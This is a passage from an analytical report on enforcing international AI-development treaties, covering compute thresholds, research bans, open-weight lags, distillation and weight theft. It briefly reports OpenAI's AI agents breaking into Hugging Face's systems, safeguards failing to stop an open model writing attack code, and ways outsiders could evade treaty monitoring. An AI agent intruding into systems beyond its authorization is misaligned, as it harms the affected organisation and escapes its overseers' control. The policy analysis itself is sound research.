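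Some improvements are hard to test on such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other papers: about 2x for networks that activate only some of their parts for each word, 3x for better training data, and 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into units. These bring the total to about 76x, which leaves a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

### Gains that grow with the training run

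The team then tested whether the missing gains appear only in larger training runs. They trained LSTMs and Transformers in a range of sizes and fitted a curve to the best results of each type:

L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the error in predicting text, C is the training compute, and 1.9 is the error that no model can remove. A and α are constants that differ between the two types of model. α is 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's error falls faster as compute grows. These exponents imply that the Transformer's advantage becomes about 2.4 times larger with every tenfold increase in its compute. The gain is therefore scale-dependent, meaning that it is larger for large training runs than for small ones. The advantage rose from 7.9x to 29x within the experiments, and the curves imply about 77x at the training budgets of 2017. By contrast, reversing four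 later improvements to the Transformer hardly changed α, so those improvements save about the same proportion of compute at any scale.

A second scale-dependent gain came from dividing compute better between model size and training data. An influential rule from 2020 favoured larger models too strongly, and researchers corrected it in 2022. Following the old rule wastes little compute in the small runs it was based on, but wastes more as runs grow.

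For a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of notable models in 2023, they attribute 352x to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, 3.7x to the corrected rule and 2.6x to everything else they counted. The total is about 3,360x, within a factor of 6.5 of the old estimate. (Readers may come across other totals, because an earlier version, summarised in MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, extrapolated to 2025.)

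These figures come from experiments that used very little compute. The final ones ran for three days on eight V100s, an Nvidia chip from 2017, so the 2023 figures extend the curves about 100,000-fold beyond the data. If the difference between the two values of α were a quarter smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485x to almost 36,000x. LSTMs might also improve more with scale if they were tuned as carefully as Transformers have been. Several earlier studies found that changing a network's design had little effect on α, although one on speech found the same difference between LSTMs and Transformers. There is therefore much better evidence that large runs gain more than there is for the size of the difference.

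If the finding holds, it helps the treaty authority. The earlier comparison of the two training budgets, A and T, assumed that better methods multiply both by the same factor. If the gains grow with scale, the authority's larger budget benefits more, so its lead would widen even if outsiders had all of its methods.

Unlike the tiny models in the ablations, a model trained at MAGIC's limit of 10^24 FLOP would get most of the known scale-dependent gains, because that limit is about 75 times the 2023 budget in the MIT calculation. But a fixed threshold would stop outsiders from gaining more through further growth in compute. The compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year, which has made existing methods more valuable each year without any new invention.

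### What a compute cap would have blocked

The case against a large slowdown comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Peter Barnett works at MIRI and co-authored its draft agreement. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models of 2024. For each one, he added up the compute for all the experiments in the original paper where he could, and noted how much hardware the researchers had.

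| Innovation | What it does | Total compute (FLOP) | Hardware (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into pieces of words | 9 × 10^18 | 0.02 |
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of current language models | 4 × 10^19 | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Rescales numbers inside the network | 1.4 × 10^20 | 0.15 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Spreads training across many chips | negligible | 50 |
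| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up a central step of the Transformer | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 |

Barnett then asked which of the 36 would have been possible under a compute cap. Limiting researchers to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 would have ruled out only about half, and so would limiting them to eight H100s. The MIRI agreement would let anyone keep clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. A cluster of 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025. A treaty threshold would also have blocked less than Barnett's GPT-2 cap, because he applied that cap to the total compute for all of a paper's experiments. The treaty proposals limit each training run separately, so a researcher could do any number of experiments that each stayed below the threshold.

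A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation. Some rearrange a calculation so that it runs faster but gives exactly the same result, which researchers can check without training a whole model. They may still need many chips for a short time, as ZeRO did.

Published papers leave out failed experiments and often the later work that shows whether a method still helps in a large model, so the true compute was higher. The catalogue also omits innovations from companies that keep their methods secret. On the other hand, researchers with a fixed allowance of compute would waste less of it, and they might turn to methods that help small models most.

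The compute used to develop new innovations has also grown, by about 2.5-fold a year excluding those that needed almost none. Barnett calculates that if this continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s to develop. Caps at that level could slow progress. They would be 10 to 100 times below what companies used for their leading models in 2025.

### How both findings can be true

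Barnett counted inventions, while Gundlach and colleagues measured how much each one contributed to progress. Half of the inventions could account for nearly all of the progress or very little of it.

The Transformer illustrates both results. Eight people developed it on a single machine with eight chips, using 25,000 times less compute than MAGIC's threshold, so a treaty of this kind would not have prevented the discovery. But according to the MIT curves, it made training about 8x more efficient for a tiny model and several hundred times more efficient for a large one. Outsiders with little compute could have invented it, but they would have gained much less from it than the authority.

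Gundlach and colleagues add that small experiments can fail to show a method's value, or even make it look worse than the old one. The mistaken rule from 2020, for example, was wrong partly because it was based on models that were too small. This problem would hold back outsiders less than it first appears to, because a method that only helps above the threshold is of no use to an outsider who stays below it, and the Transformer was already clearly better at small scale.

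Outsiders limited to a fixed amount of compute might improve their efficiency by a factor of about 1.5 each year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* takes that rate, for small training runs, from the MIT work. A developer who had the Transformer in 2017 and stayed at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would have progressed at about the same rate, since the corrected rule and the smaller improvements multiply to roughly 10x over the six years to 2023. At that pace, the compute needed for a capability would take almost six years to fall tenfold, compared with 25 months at r = 3.

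But this rate leaves out post-training and most of the gains from better data, which may account for most recent progress. Small-scale progress may also be faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also reports that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's error in predicting text by a factor of 700, or about 2.5x a year. Part of that gain may come from using chips more fully, which saves time without saving operations. The work was also done in the open, so anyone could build on the latest improvement. So 1.5x to 2.5x a year is a plausible range for outsiders who have to invent their own methods, though nobody has observed researchers in that position.

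### What a research ban would prohibit

Even efficiency gains of 2x a year would compound to about a thousandfold in a decade, so the MIRI agreement would restrict research as well as compute. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the importance of scale-dependent gains is moderate evidence that limiting algorithmic progress without limiting compute would be ineffective. Growing compute budgets would keep making existing methods more valuable even if nobody invented new ones.

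The draft by Scher and colleagues covers four kinds of work:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- ways of training a model across many scattered computers, or of evading the thresholds;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A new international body would sort this work into prohibited research and controlled research, which could continue under monitoring. Members could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

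Scher and colleagues give three reasons for going this far. One is that steady progress would eventually bring dangerous models within reach of home computers. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency, because steady progress at least warns that the treaty is weakening. They cite an estimate that the Transformer cut compute needs 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of normal progress. The MIT estimate of 77-fold, for the compute budgets of that time, would make the jump much larger.

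The remaining reason is that a different kind of AI might need far less compute than today's neural networks. Scher and colleagues argue that much more efficient methods must be possible, because people learn from much less data than current models do. This risk is the hardest to judge, since there is no trend to extrapolate. It is also the risk that a compute threshold reduces least.

Under a monopoly, such a ban would apply only to outsiders. The authority would continue its research and could offer jobs to the people it had put out of work. The International Science and Technology Center similarly gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work from 1994 so that they wouldn't sell their skills. But the authority's own discoveries could still leak, a risk that the MIRI agreement avoids by stopping the work everywhere.

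### Watching the researchers

Verifying a research ban is conceivable only because few people do AI research at the highest level. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named in the reports on six leading models and, after allowing for companies that publish no such lists, estimated that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They think the group that really matters numbers in the hundreds. By comparison, about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics.

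Each member state would set up an agency to stay in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields and to punish violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research, track where they worked, and place auditors in organisations that looked risky. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and an offer of asylum with their families, and non-disclosure agreements could not bind them. If there was credible evidence about a site, the host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in.

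Inspectors would also look at permitted training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which could use only approved methods. An unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done banned research. This may be the most useful check, because it is aimed at the results of research and doesn't depend on anyone talking. But it could miss runs at the bottom of that range. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s can complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in about a week, and nobody would monitor them.

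These measures work best against large organisations. A secret project with hundreds of staff has hundreds of potential whistleblowers, and people would probably notice if many well-known researchers disappeared from public life. But finding a better method can take far fewer people than building a leading model. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the Transformer, had only eight authors, and a secret project of that size would have few potential whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues concede that work on alternative kinds of AI might involve only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

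Researchers could also move to uncooperative states, which *The Closing Window*, also by Barnett, names as one way for research restrictions to fail. Interviews and employment records work only where governments cooperate. Researchers who moved would have less compute than before, particularly if export controls kept chips out of their new country, but judging by Barnett's catalogue, eight H100s might still be enough for a lot of their work. They would also take with them what they had learned at the leading companies, which no later inspection could undo. Generous salaries at the authority would probably prevent more departures than penalties would, but they would not stop people who leave out of loyalty to a government or opposition to the treaty.

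States might run secret programmes. *The Closing Window* observes that this is a problem even if none exist, because each country has to convince its rivals that it has none, and governments that won't open military data centres are unlikely to open classified research. Under the draft agreement, a challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, so it appears that either could block an inspection of its own sites. Each would still have its intelligence services and the right to use sanctions or, as a last resort, force against a violator, but these are blunt responses to a suspicion about a few dozen scientists.

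### The cost to ordinary science

Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and hope to keep the ban narrow. That would be difficult with methods like those in Barnett's catalogue, because splitting text efficiently, keeping a network's numbers in range and speeding up its calculations help both general models and models that read medical scans or protein sequences. An official would have to decide in each case whether an improvement was mainly for the specialized application, and could not reverse a mistaken approval once the work was published.

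The ban on better chips would reach even further, into an industry whose main chip and equipment companies employ roughly a million people, though only a small fraction of them do work that would be restricted. There would also be constitutional objections in the United States. Since 1946, American law has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that violates freedom of speech.

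A narrow ban lets a larger number of useful methods reach outsiders, while a broad one gives governments, universities and companies more reason to oppose the treaty. The draft leaves the ban's scope to an international body that could revise it as conditions change. That flexibility would help the body respond to surprises, but would also expose it to constant lobbying from people whose work was banned.

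### AI systems that do the research

A research ban that relies on monitoring researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research. By 2026 AI systems were contributing a good deal to this work, but exactly how much is hard to determine because most of the figures come from the laboratories themselves.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects several figures on the use of AI in AI development. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's tests, gives a self-reported productivity gain of roughly 4x. Anthropic has also reported that its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI stated in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. None of these figures measures how many better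 training methods the systems have found. Engineers can produce far more code without making discoveries any faster, and the 100-fold increase may have started from a very small share. In a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, technical workers estimated smaller gains of 1.4x to 2x, though these are also impressions of their own work.

The paper, which appeared in September 2026, uses such figures to examine whether AI progress has become self-sustaining, meaning that better AI speeds up research enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. It measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the same kind of common scale as the Rosetta Stone paper. The index rises by about 6.5 points when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7. Efficiency and research effort have historically grown at about the same rate, so for progress to sustain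 itself, those 6.5 points must also raise research effort by a factor of about 2.7, or roughly 15% per point. The paper's rough estimate of the actual effect since coding agents appeared is 9% per point.

By this calculation, the feedback was growing but not yet strong enough to make progress self-sustaining. The estimate relies on reported gains for engineers and a guess about how laboratories divide their spending, so the gap between 9% and 15% is too small to be reassuring. Progress could also matter for a treaty without being self-sustaining. If AI only doubled what a small group of outsiders could do, a ban based on tracking people would miss half of their effective workforce.

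But outsiders would benefit less than today's laboratories. By one estimate in the paper, only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and most of the rest went into experiments. If automated researchers need many experiments to make progress, outsiders would soon run short of chips to test their ideas. An attempt to measure how far extra research labour can replace experiments was inconclusive. The paper also predicts that AI will help most where results are easy to check, such as making an existing calculation run faster. Many improvements of that kind have a limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at best double its speed. The largest gain in the MIT study came from a new architecture, and architectures are harder to check automatically.

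Outsiders would first need the automated researcher itself. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, according to *The Closing Window*, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. An outsider with 16 H100s could therefore use some to generate ideas and the rest to run experiments, without any colleagues who could blow the whistle or whom inspectors could interview. Scher and colleagues want their agreement in force before such systems exist, and judged in August 2025 that existing models didn't obviously qualify as automated researchers. Once the weights of a capable one were public, inspectors would have to monitor inference on clusters far smaller than the ones these treaties would register.

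## What outsiders could copy: open weights, distillation, leaked research and stolen models

Outsiders can copy a capability with far fewer resources than it takes to develop one. They can download weights that a developer has published, train a model on a stronger model's answers, learn from the authority's research, or steal the authority's weights. A treaty could make all of this harder, but it could not take back the powerful models that are already public.

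### How far open-weight models trail the leaders

Anyone can test an open-weight model, so researchers can measure how long such models take to match the best closed ones, which companies offer only through their own services. In October 2025 Epoch AI used its Epoch Capabilities Index to put the average lag since January 2023 at three months. In May 2026 it found that the lag had grown to four months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures only hacking skills and reports a longer but shrinking lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research on the subject, has the newest figures.

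| Ability tested | Period or models covered | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| Hacking | Models released April and June 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Visual reasoning (furniture assembly) | Published September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
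| Hacking | Published October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

For the May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for noise in the scores, it resampled them many times and recalculated the index each time. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. This is a lenient test, and the average lag would have been six months if Epoch AI had required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright. The gap on the index averaged 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

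Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true lag may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, probably because their developers work harder at raising scores on the public ones. Leading companies also keep some of their best models to themselves, and the index can't include models that outsiders haven't tested. But the newest open-weight models seem to be useful for real work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody did anything economically valuable with DeepSeek-R1, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models from the summer of 2026, can do many of the coding tasks that Anthropic's customers pay for.

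AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated computer networks that they had to attack from start to finish. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On one simulated attack, which had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it had fewer of them and the networks had no active defenders. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it didn't try to maximize their performance.

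The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

A short lag can hide a large difference in ability, because the leading models sometimes improve in jumps. In April 2026 AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing, from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It warns that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will match these jumps, and early evidence suggests they had not done so by July. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest leading models. Yet it was stronger than GLM-5.2,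 according to The Decoder, and its safeguards did not stop it from writing attack code or carrying out other offensive operations. CAISI had earlier judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but still well behind the strongest closed American models.

### Why nobody can recall a released model

A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban users, fix weak safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently gives up these options when it publishes the weights. People can copy the weights, pass them on and run the model where nobody is watching. They can also retrain it so that it no longer refuses harmful requests.

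Model weights are small enough to spread easily. According to *The Closing Window*, the weights of the top open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If a developer had shared weights with only a few people, the authorities might be able to stop the weights from spreading further, but would find it extremely hard to verify that no other copies existed. The paper calls the release of a catastrophically dangerous model "almost impossible" to reverse.

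Confiscating hardware would not help much either, because people can run capable models at home. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models within a year.

Some publicly released models are already useful to attackers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but had not yet delivered them to users. A treaty signed after that would still have left this ability with everyone who had downloaded the model.

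People who hold a released model can also improve it. Shayne Longpre, an AI policy researcher at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that much of today's progress comes after a model's release, from training the model further and giving it more computing time to answer.

DeepSeek's own models show how far further training can improve an existing model. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took an estimated 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and scores 133 on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek trained it further, first into R1 and a year later into V3.2, which scores 146 at an estimated total of 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The extra training, about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, accompanied a gain of 13 points, which is more than the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026. MAGIC's limit for an entirely new model would be slightly higher than the compute used for this extra training.

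Outsiders might not be able to repeat this. Each of those scores is uncertain by several points, and DeepSeek had the staff and chips for many experiments. Much of the gain came from teaching the model to reason at length. The best models published today already have a lot of that training, so further work on them may add less.

A treaty could at least reduce the number of new releases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026, took about 10^25 FLOP to train. That is ten times MAGIC's limit, so nobody outside the authority could lawfully train another model on that scale. Forethought's limit is a hundred times the compute used for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so under that treaty developers could keep training and releasing such models without approval, unless members separately agreed to ban releases.

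Such a ban would have drawbacks. AISI notes that people can run open-weight models privately, without sending data to the developer, adapt them to special tasks, and rely on them not to change or disappear. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, needs access to the weights. Open-weight models also help defend against cyberattacks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. The risk researcher Henry Papadatos considers this overstated, because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

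Governments have barely begun to regulate the release of open-weight models. The White House's voluntary 2026 framework provides for reviewing certain closed models for hacking risks, but as of August it reportedly didn't cover open-weight ones. A treaty banning open-weight releases would need the support of these governments and of the Chinese companies that publish many of the best open-weight models.

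### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation takes little compute because the stronger model's developer has already done the hardest part. That model's answers are ready-made examples of the behaviour the imitator wants. Without them, a model has to learn good reasoning from ordinary text of very mixed quality, or by trial and error, which wastes many attempts.

DeepSeek showed this by training several of Alibaba's published Qwen2.5 models on answers from R1. Anson Ho collects the results in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). AIME and MATH test mathematics, and GPQA consists of difficult science questions.

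| Model | Weights used at each step | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the original) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B, trained on R1's answers | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B, trained on R1's answers | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B, trained on R1's answers | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B, trained on R1's answers | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

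The largest distilled model came close to R1 on every test. The smallest kept most of R1's score on MATH but less than half of its score on GPQA, so an outsider who needs only one narrow skill can copy it into a much smaller model. Ho would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the teacher's broad range of abilities.

Ho estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Training a network takes roughly six operations per weight for every token. One pass through that much text with a 32-billion-weight model would therefore take

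6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 8 × 10^20 FLOP.

That is less than a thousandth of MAGIC's limit. The 16 H100s that the MIRI agreement would leave unmonitored could do it in about a day and a half. The imitator needs a decent starting model, but Alibaba had already published one. An outsider under a treaty could train a public model on answers from the authority's newest one.

It is less clear how much training compute distillation saves overall. On GPQA, the distilled Qwen models did as well as models with several times more pre-training compute. The saving was far larger on MATH, so Ho distrusts conclusions from any single test. He also considers Olmo 3, an open model that beat its rivals across several tests with a sixth of the training data. Its developers combined distillation with other methods, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. From this and a few similar cases,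 Ho tentatively concludes that distillation cuts the compute needed to train a model with broad abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

A saving of that size would not let outsiders match an authority that trains with a thousand times their compute. It would matter more if they only needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If the compute required for that level otherwise fell threefold a year, a fivefold saving from distillation would let them reach it about a year and a half sooner.

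Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot (the developer of Kimi K3) and MiniMax, of training on the outputs of its Claude models. Anthropic competes with all three, and its accusation doesn't establish how much they gained. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have been able to collect 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times as many as it takes to distil R1. The researcher Nathan Lambert thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. He also argues that distillation can't fully explain models that reason well on many kinds of tasks, because these usually need large-scale trial and error of their own.

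The Decoder suggested that distillation may help explain why Kimi K3 is so much worse than the American models at hacking. If so, one reason may be that companies block their models from answering many dangerous requests, which leaves imitators with fewer examples to learn from. A treaty authority could exploit this by offering models that help with medicine or engineering but refuse requests close to weapons or AI research. But general reasoning ability is also useful for dangerous work, and the authority could hardly remove it without making the service worthless.

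Distillation remains a serious problem for Forethought's plan to sell compliant countries access to the project's models. Usage limits on each customer would not stop a government from distilling the models. If a million people in one country each received about 3,000 words of answers, they would have 4 billion tokens in total. Much of that would be useless as training data, but a government could choose the questions to get more useful answers.

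The authority could instead reserve its strongest models for itself or a few trusted customers, as companies sometimes do, and sell older or weaker ones. Outsiders would then learn only from models that the authority had already surpassed. They would also gain less from complying with the treaty, and might have more reason to build or steal something better.

### Papers, staff and the knowledge that something works

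A published paper gives outsiders a method and usually some evidence that it works. A former employee may also know how to make it work at scale and which alternatives failed, which papers seldom report. Even people with neither can learn from a new product that what it does is possible. Ho compares this with the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has made a breakthrough, others are willing to put much more effort into repeating it.

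Two cases in Epoch AI's newsletter suggest that outsiders don't need much more than that. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein model, within seven months of its release, using limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months. DeepSeek-R1 took an estimated 4 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with perhaps 4 × 10^25 for o1, although the o1 figure is speculative.

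Other breakthroughs took longer to copy. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that more than a year passed before an open-weight model, Meta's Llama-3-405B, matched GPT-4, while R1 followed the preview version of o1 after four months. One likely explanation is that GPT-4's advantage came largely from the size of its training run, so Meta needed a huge run to match it. The main advance in o1 was a kind of post-training that others could add to models they already had. If so, the authority could protect advances that depend on scale much better than those that depend on ideas.

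Ho doubts that such copying could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Even if a company knew exactly how a rival's new model worked on the day of its release, it would need perhaps three months to train its own. In practice it would need longer, because it would have to find out what works. MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently can't rely on their rivals' discoveries.

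The leading laboratories also get ideas from others, by reading the academic literature and hiring from smaller laboratories. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, roughly twice as much as their counterparts at DeepSeek, even after Ho adjusts for the cost of living. A treaty authority could recruit in the same way, and could read everything outsiders publish while publishing nothing itself.

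The authority could stop publishing papers on the day the treaty took effect, but outside researchers would keep what they already knew. Their knowledge would go out of date as the authority developed new methods, though they would start from the methods of the last year of open publication.

The authority could not easily hide its successes either. If it sold access to a system that did a month of engineering work in an hour, everyone would know that such a system was possible. It could conceal this only by not using the system in public, which would withhold the benefits meant to persuade countries to comply. Strict secrecy would also stop independent scientists from checking the authority's safety claims.

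### Stolen weights

A thief who obtained the authority's weights would have the model's full capabilities at once, whereas distillation gives an outsider only an imperfect imitation and a leaked method still requires a training run. The stolen model would run on a few chips, though running thousands of copies in parallel would require far more hardware.

*The Closing Window* explains that ordinary training spreads many copies of the weights across many chips, and that developers save further copies along the way. The authority would have to protect all of these for as long as they existed. Even if it later deleted a dangerous model, nobody knows how it could prove to other states that every copy was gone. *The Closing Window* also warns that a developer may itself try to take weights out of secure hardware, which would be much easier for it than for an outside attacker. Guards and inspectors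 would therefore have to watch the authority's own staff and contractors.

Leaks don't require a sophisticated attack. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone had posted them publicly. That model was valuable mainly to hobbyists and academics. Intelligence agencies would try much harder to obtain the most capable AI, particularly if the treaty barred their countries from building their own.

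Forethought's draft treaty counts a model as secure only if nobody can steal it, even through a cyberattack by a state, and nobody can realistically alter it into an unsafe one. A monopoly would make this standard easier to meet, since fewer organisations would hold dangerous weights. But Forethought acknowledges that an international project would involve more actors than a national one and could be harder to secure. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, spread across other founding members, and private companies would do the development work under contract.

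Splitting the weights among the founders deals with only part of this problem. Forethought proposes it mainly to stop the United States from taking sole control of the finished system. If the encryption worked, a thief who broke into one country's vault would get a useless fragment. But the authority would have to recombine the parts whenever it ran the model, and splitting them would do little to protect the copies that exist during training. The founders would also have kill switches that could shut down the authority's data centres but would have no effect on a copy elsewhere.

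Strong security would also slow the authority down, because researchers work faster when they can inspect a model freely, share results and discuss problems with colleagues outside their group. Forethought expects some of the best researchers to be reluctant to accept burdensome security rules, and hopes that an international project would attract them more than a purely national one.

Forethought also tries to make theft less attractive. It would reserve 10% of the project's equity for countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. A country that attacked a member would lose this share along with its other benefits. This might work well against a small country that could do little with stolen weights and has a lot to gain from trade. It is a weaker deterrent against a large rival that fears permanent military inferiority. The penalty also depends on someone noticing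 the theft. A government that had secretly copied a model could keep collecting its share of the profits.

A thief would at least have reasons to keep the model secret, since publishing it would reveal the theft and give every other outsider the same advantage. Stolen weights might therefore reach only one government, whereas an open release is available to everyone from the first day.

### What is already public, and what an authority could withhold

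A treaty could greatly reduce the spread of new models and knowledge, but it could do almost nothing about what is already public when it takes effect. The amount already public grows every month until the signing.

Negotiations might even speed the spread of open weights. *The Closing Window* warns that governments expecting a ban may stockpile chips. They could stockpile weights far more easily, because an extra copy of a public model costs almost nothing. Companies might also hurry to publish models before the treaty forbade it. Members could limit this by agreeing to pause releases before they negotiated the rest of the treaty.

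Outsiders would have at least the capability of the existing stock of public models from the first day. If members signed in late 2026, outsiders would begin with hacking abilities that the best closed models had reached about half a year earlier, at least on Epoch AI's tests. They could then improve the public models through post-training. Measures to protect the authority's own secrets would not change this.

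The measured lags are a poor guide to what would happen under a treaty because, like the catch-up rates, they come from an open field in which imitators can use what the leaders publish and sell. If the authority published and sold nothing, and outsiders couldn't exceed 10^24 FLOP, a four-month lag could easily grow to years.

The lag would also depend on who stayed outside. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would likely need a couple of years. These rough estimates measure the time to reach today's frontier, and an authority that kept advancing would be further ahead. Still, they suggest that China's membership could matter more to a monopoly than any of its security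 measures. Forethought's plan encourages China to join but doesn't depend on it, so the strongest outsider could remain free to train just below 10^27 FLOP.

The lag may also be shorter than we would expect from secrecy alone. Outsiders would have the public models, the methods published before the treaty and many experienced researchers. Governments might spend more than any company does now if they feared being shut out for good. Outsiders would also narrow the gap whenever the authority paused.

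The authority would have to choose how much of the lag to trade for cooperation. If it offered outsiders only models at least a year old, for example, compliant countries would still get something useful, but outsiders could distil only capabilities the authority had long since surpassed. That might be enough for a project that only has to stay ahead. It would not be safe for MAGIC unless the older models and everything outsiders could make from them were below the dangerous level.

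## Estimating when outsiders could match the monopoly

Outsiders who can't copy a dangerous capability have to train it themselves. A short formula roughly estimates when they could do so, based on how much compute they have and how fast the compute needed falls. For a small hidden cluster, the estimate ranges from about two years to more than twelve. A well-equipped state that stays out of the treaty may need less than a year.

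### The formula

Suppose that the authority first reaches the capability with a training run of 10^27 FLOP. This is the limit in Forethought's proposal. It is also the level at which two of the four proposals with specific limits in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI treaties, would ban training outright. Outsiders can train the same capability after about

t = ln(10^27 / U) / ln(r × g) years.

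U is the number of operations the outsiders' hardware can perform in a year at the time the authority succeeds. The gap, 10^27/U, is the number of years the outsiders would have to compute if nothing changed. As before, r is the factor by which the requirement falls each year, and g is the factor by which the outsiders' hardware grows each year. The gap shrinks by a factor of r × g each year, and the logarithms give the number of years until it reaches one, when the outsiders could finish the job in a year of computing.

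At time t, the outsiders still have to train the model. They could start a year-long run immediately, or wait for better methods and do a shorter one. With constant hardware, they finish soonest with a run of 1/ln(r) years, which is 11 months at r = 3 and four months at r = 20. The model is then ready about a year after t at r = 3, and about eight months after t at r = 20.

The formula also assumes that outsiders start with methods as good as the authority's. If their methods are one-fifth as efficient, the gap is five times as large, which adds about a year and a half at r = 3.

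### From sixteen chips to a hundred thousand

At 10^15 operations a second and 40% use, one H100 performs about 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. Setting g = 1 means that outsiders never add to their hardware, as if export controls and chip tracking worked perfectly.

The smallest case is a cluster of 16 H100s, the most that the MIRI agreement would leave unmonitored. It performs about 2 × 10^23 FLOP a year, so the gap is about 5,000-fold. At r = 3,

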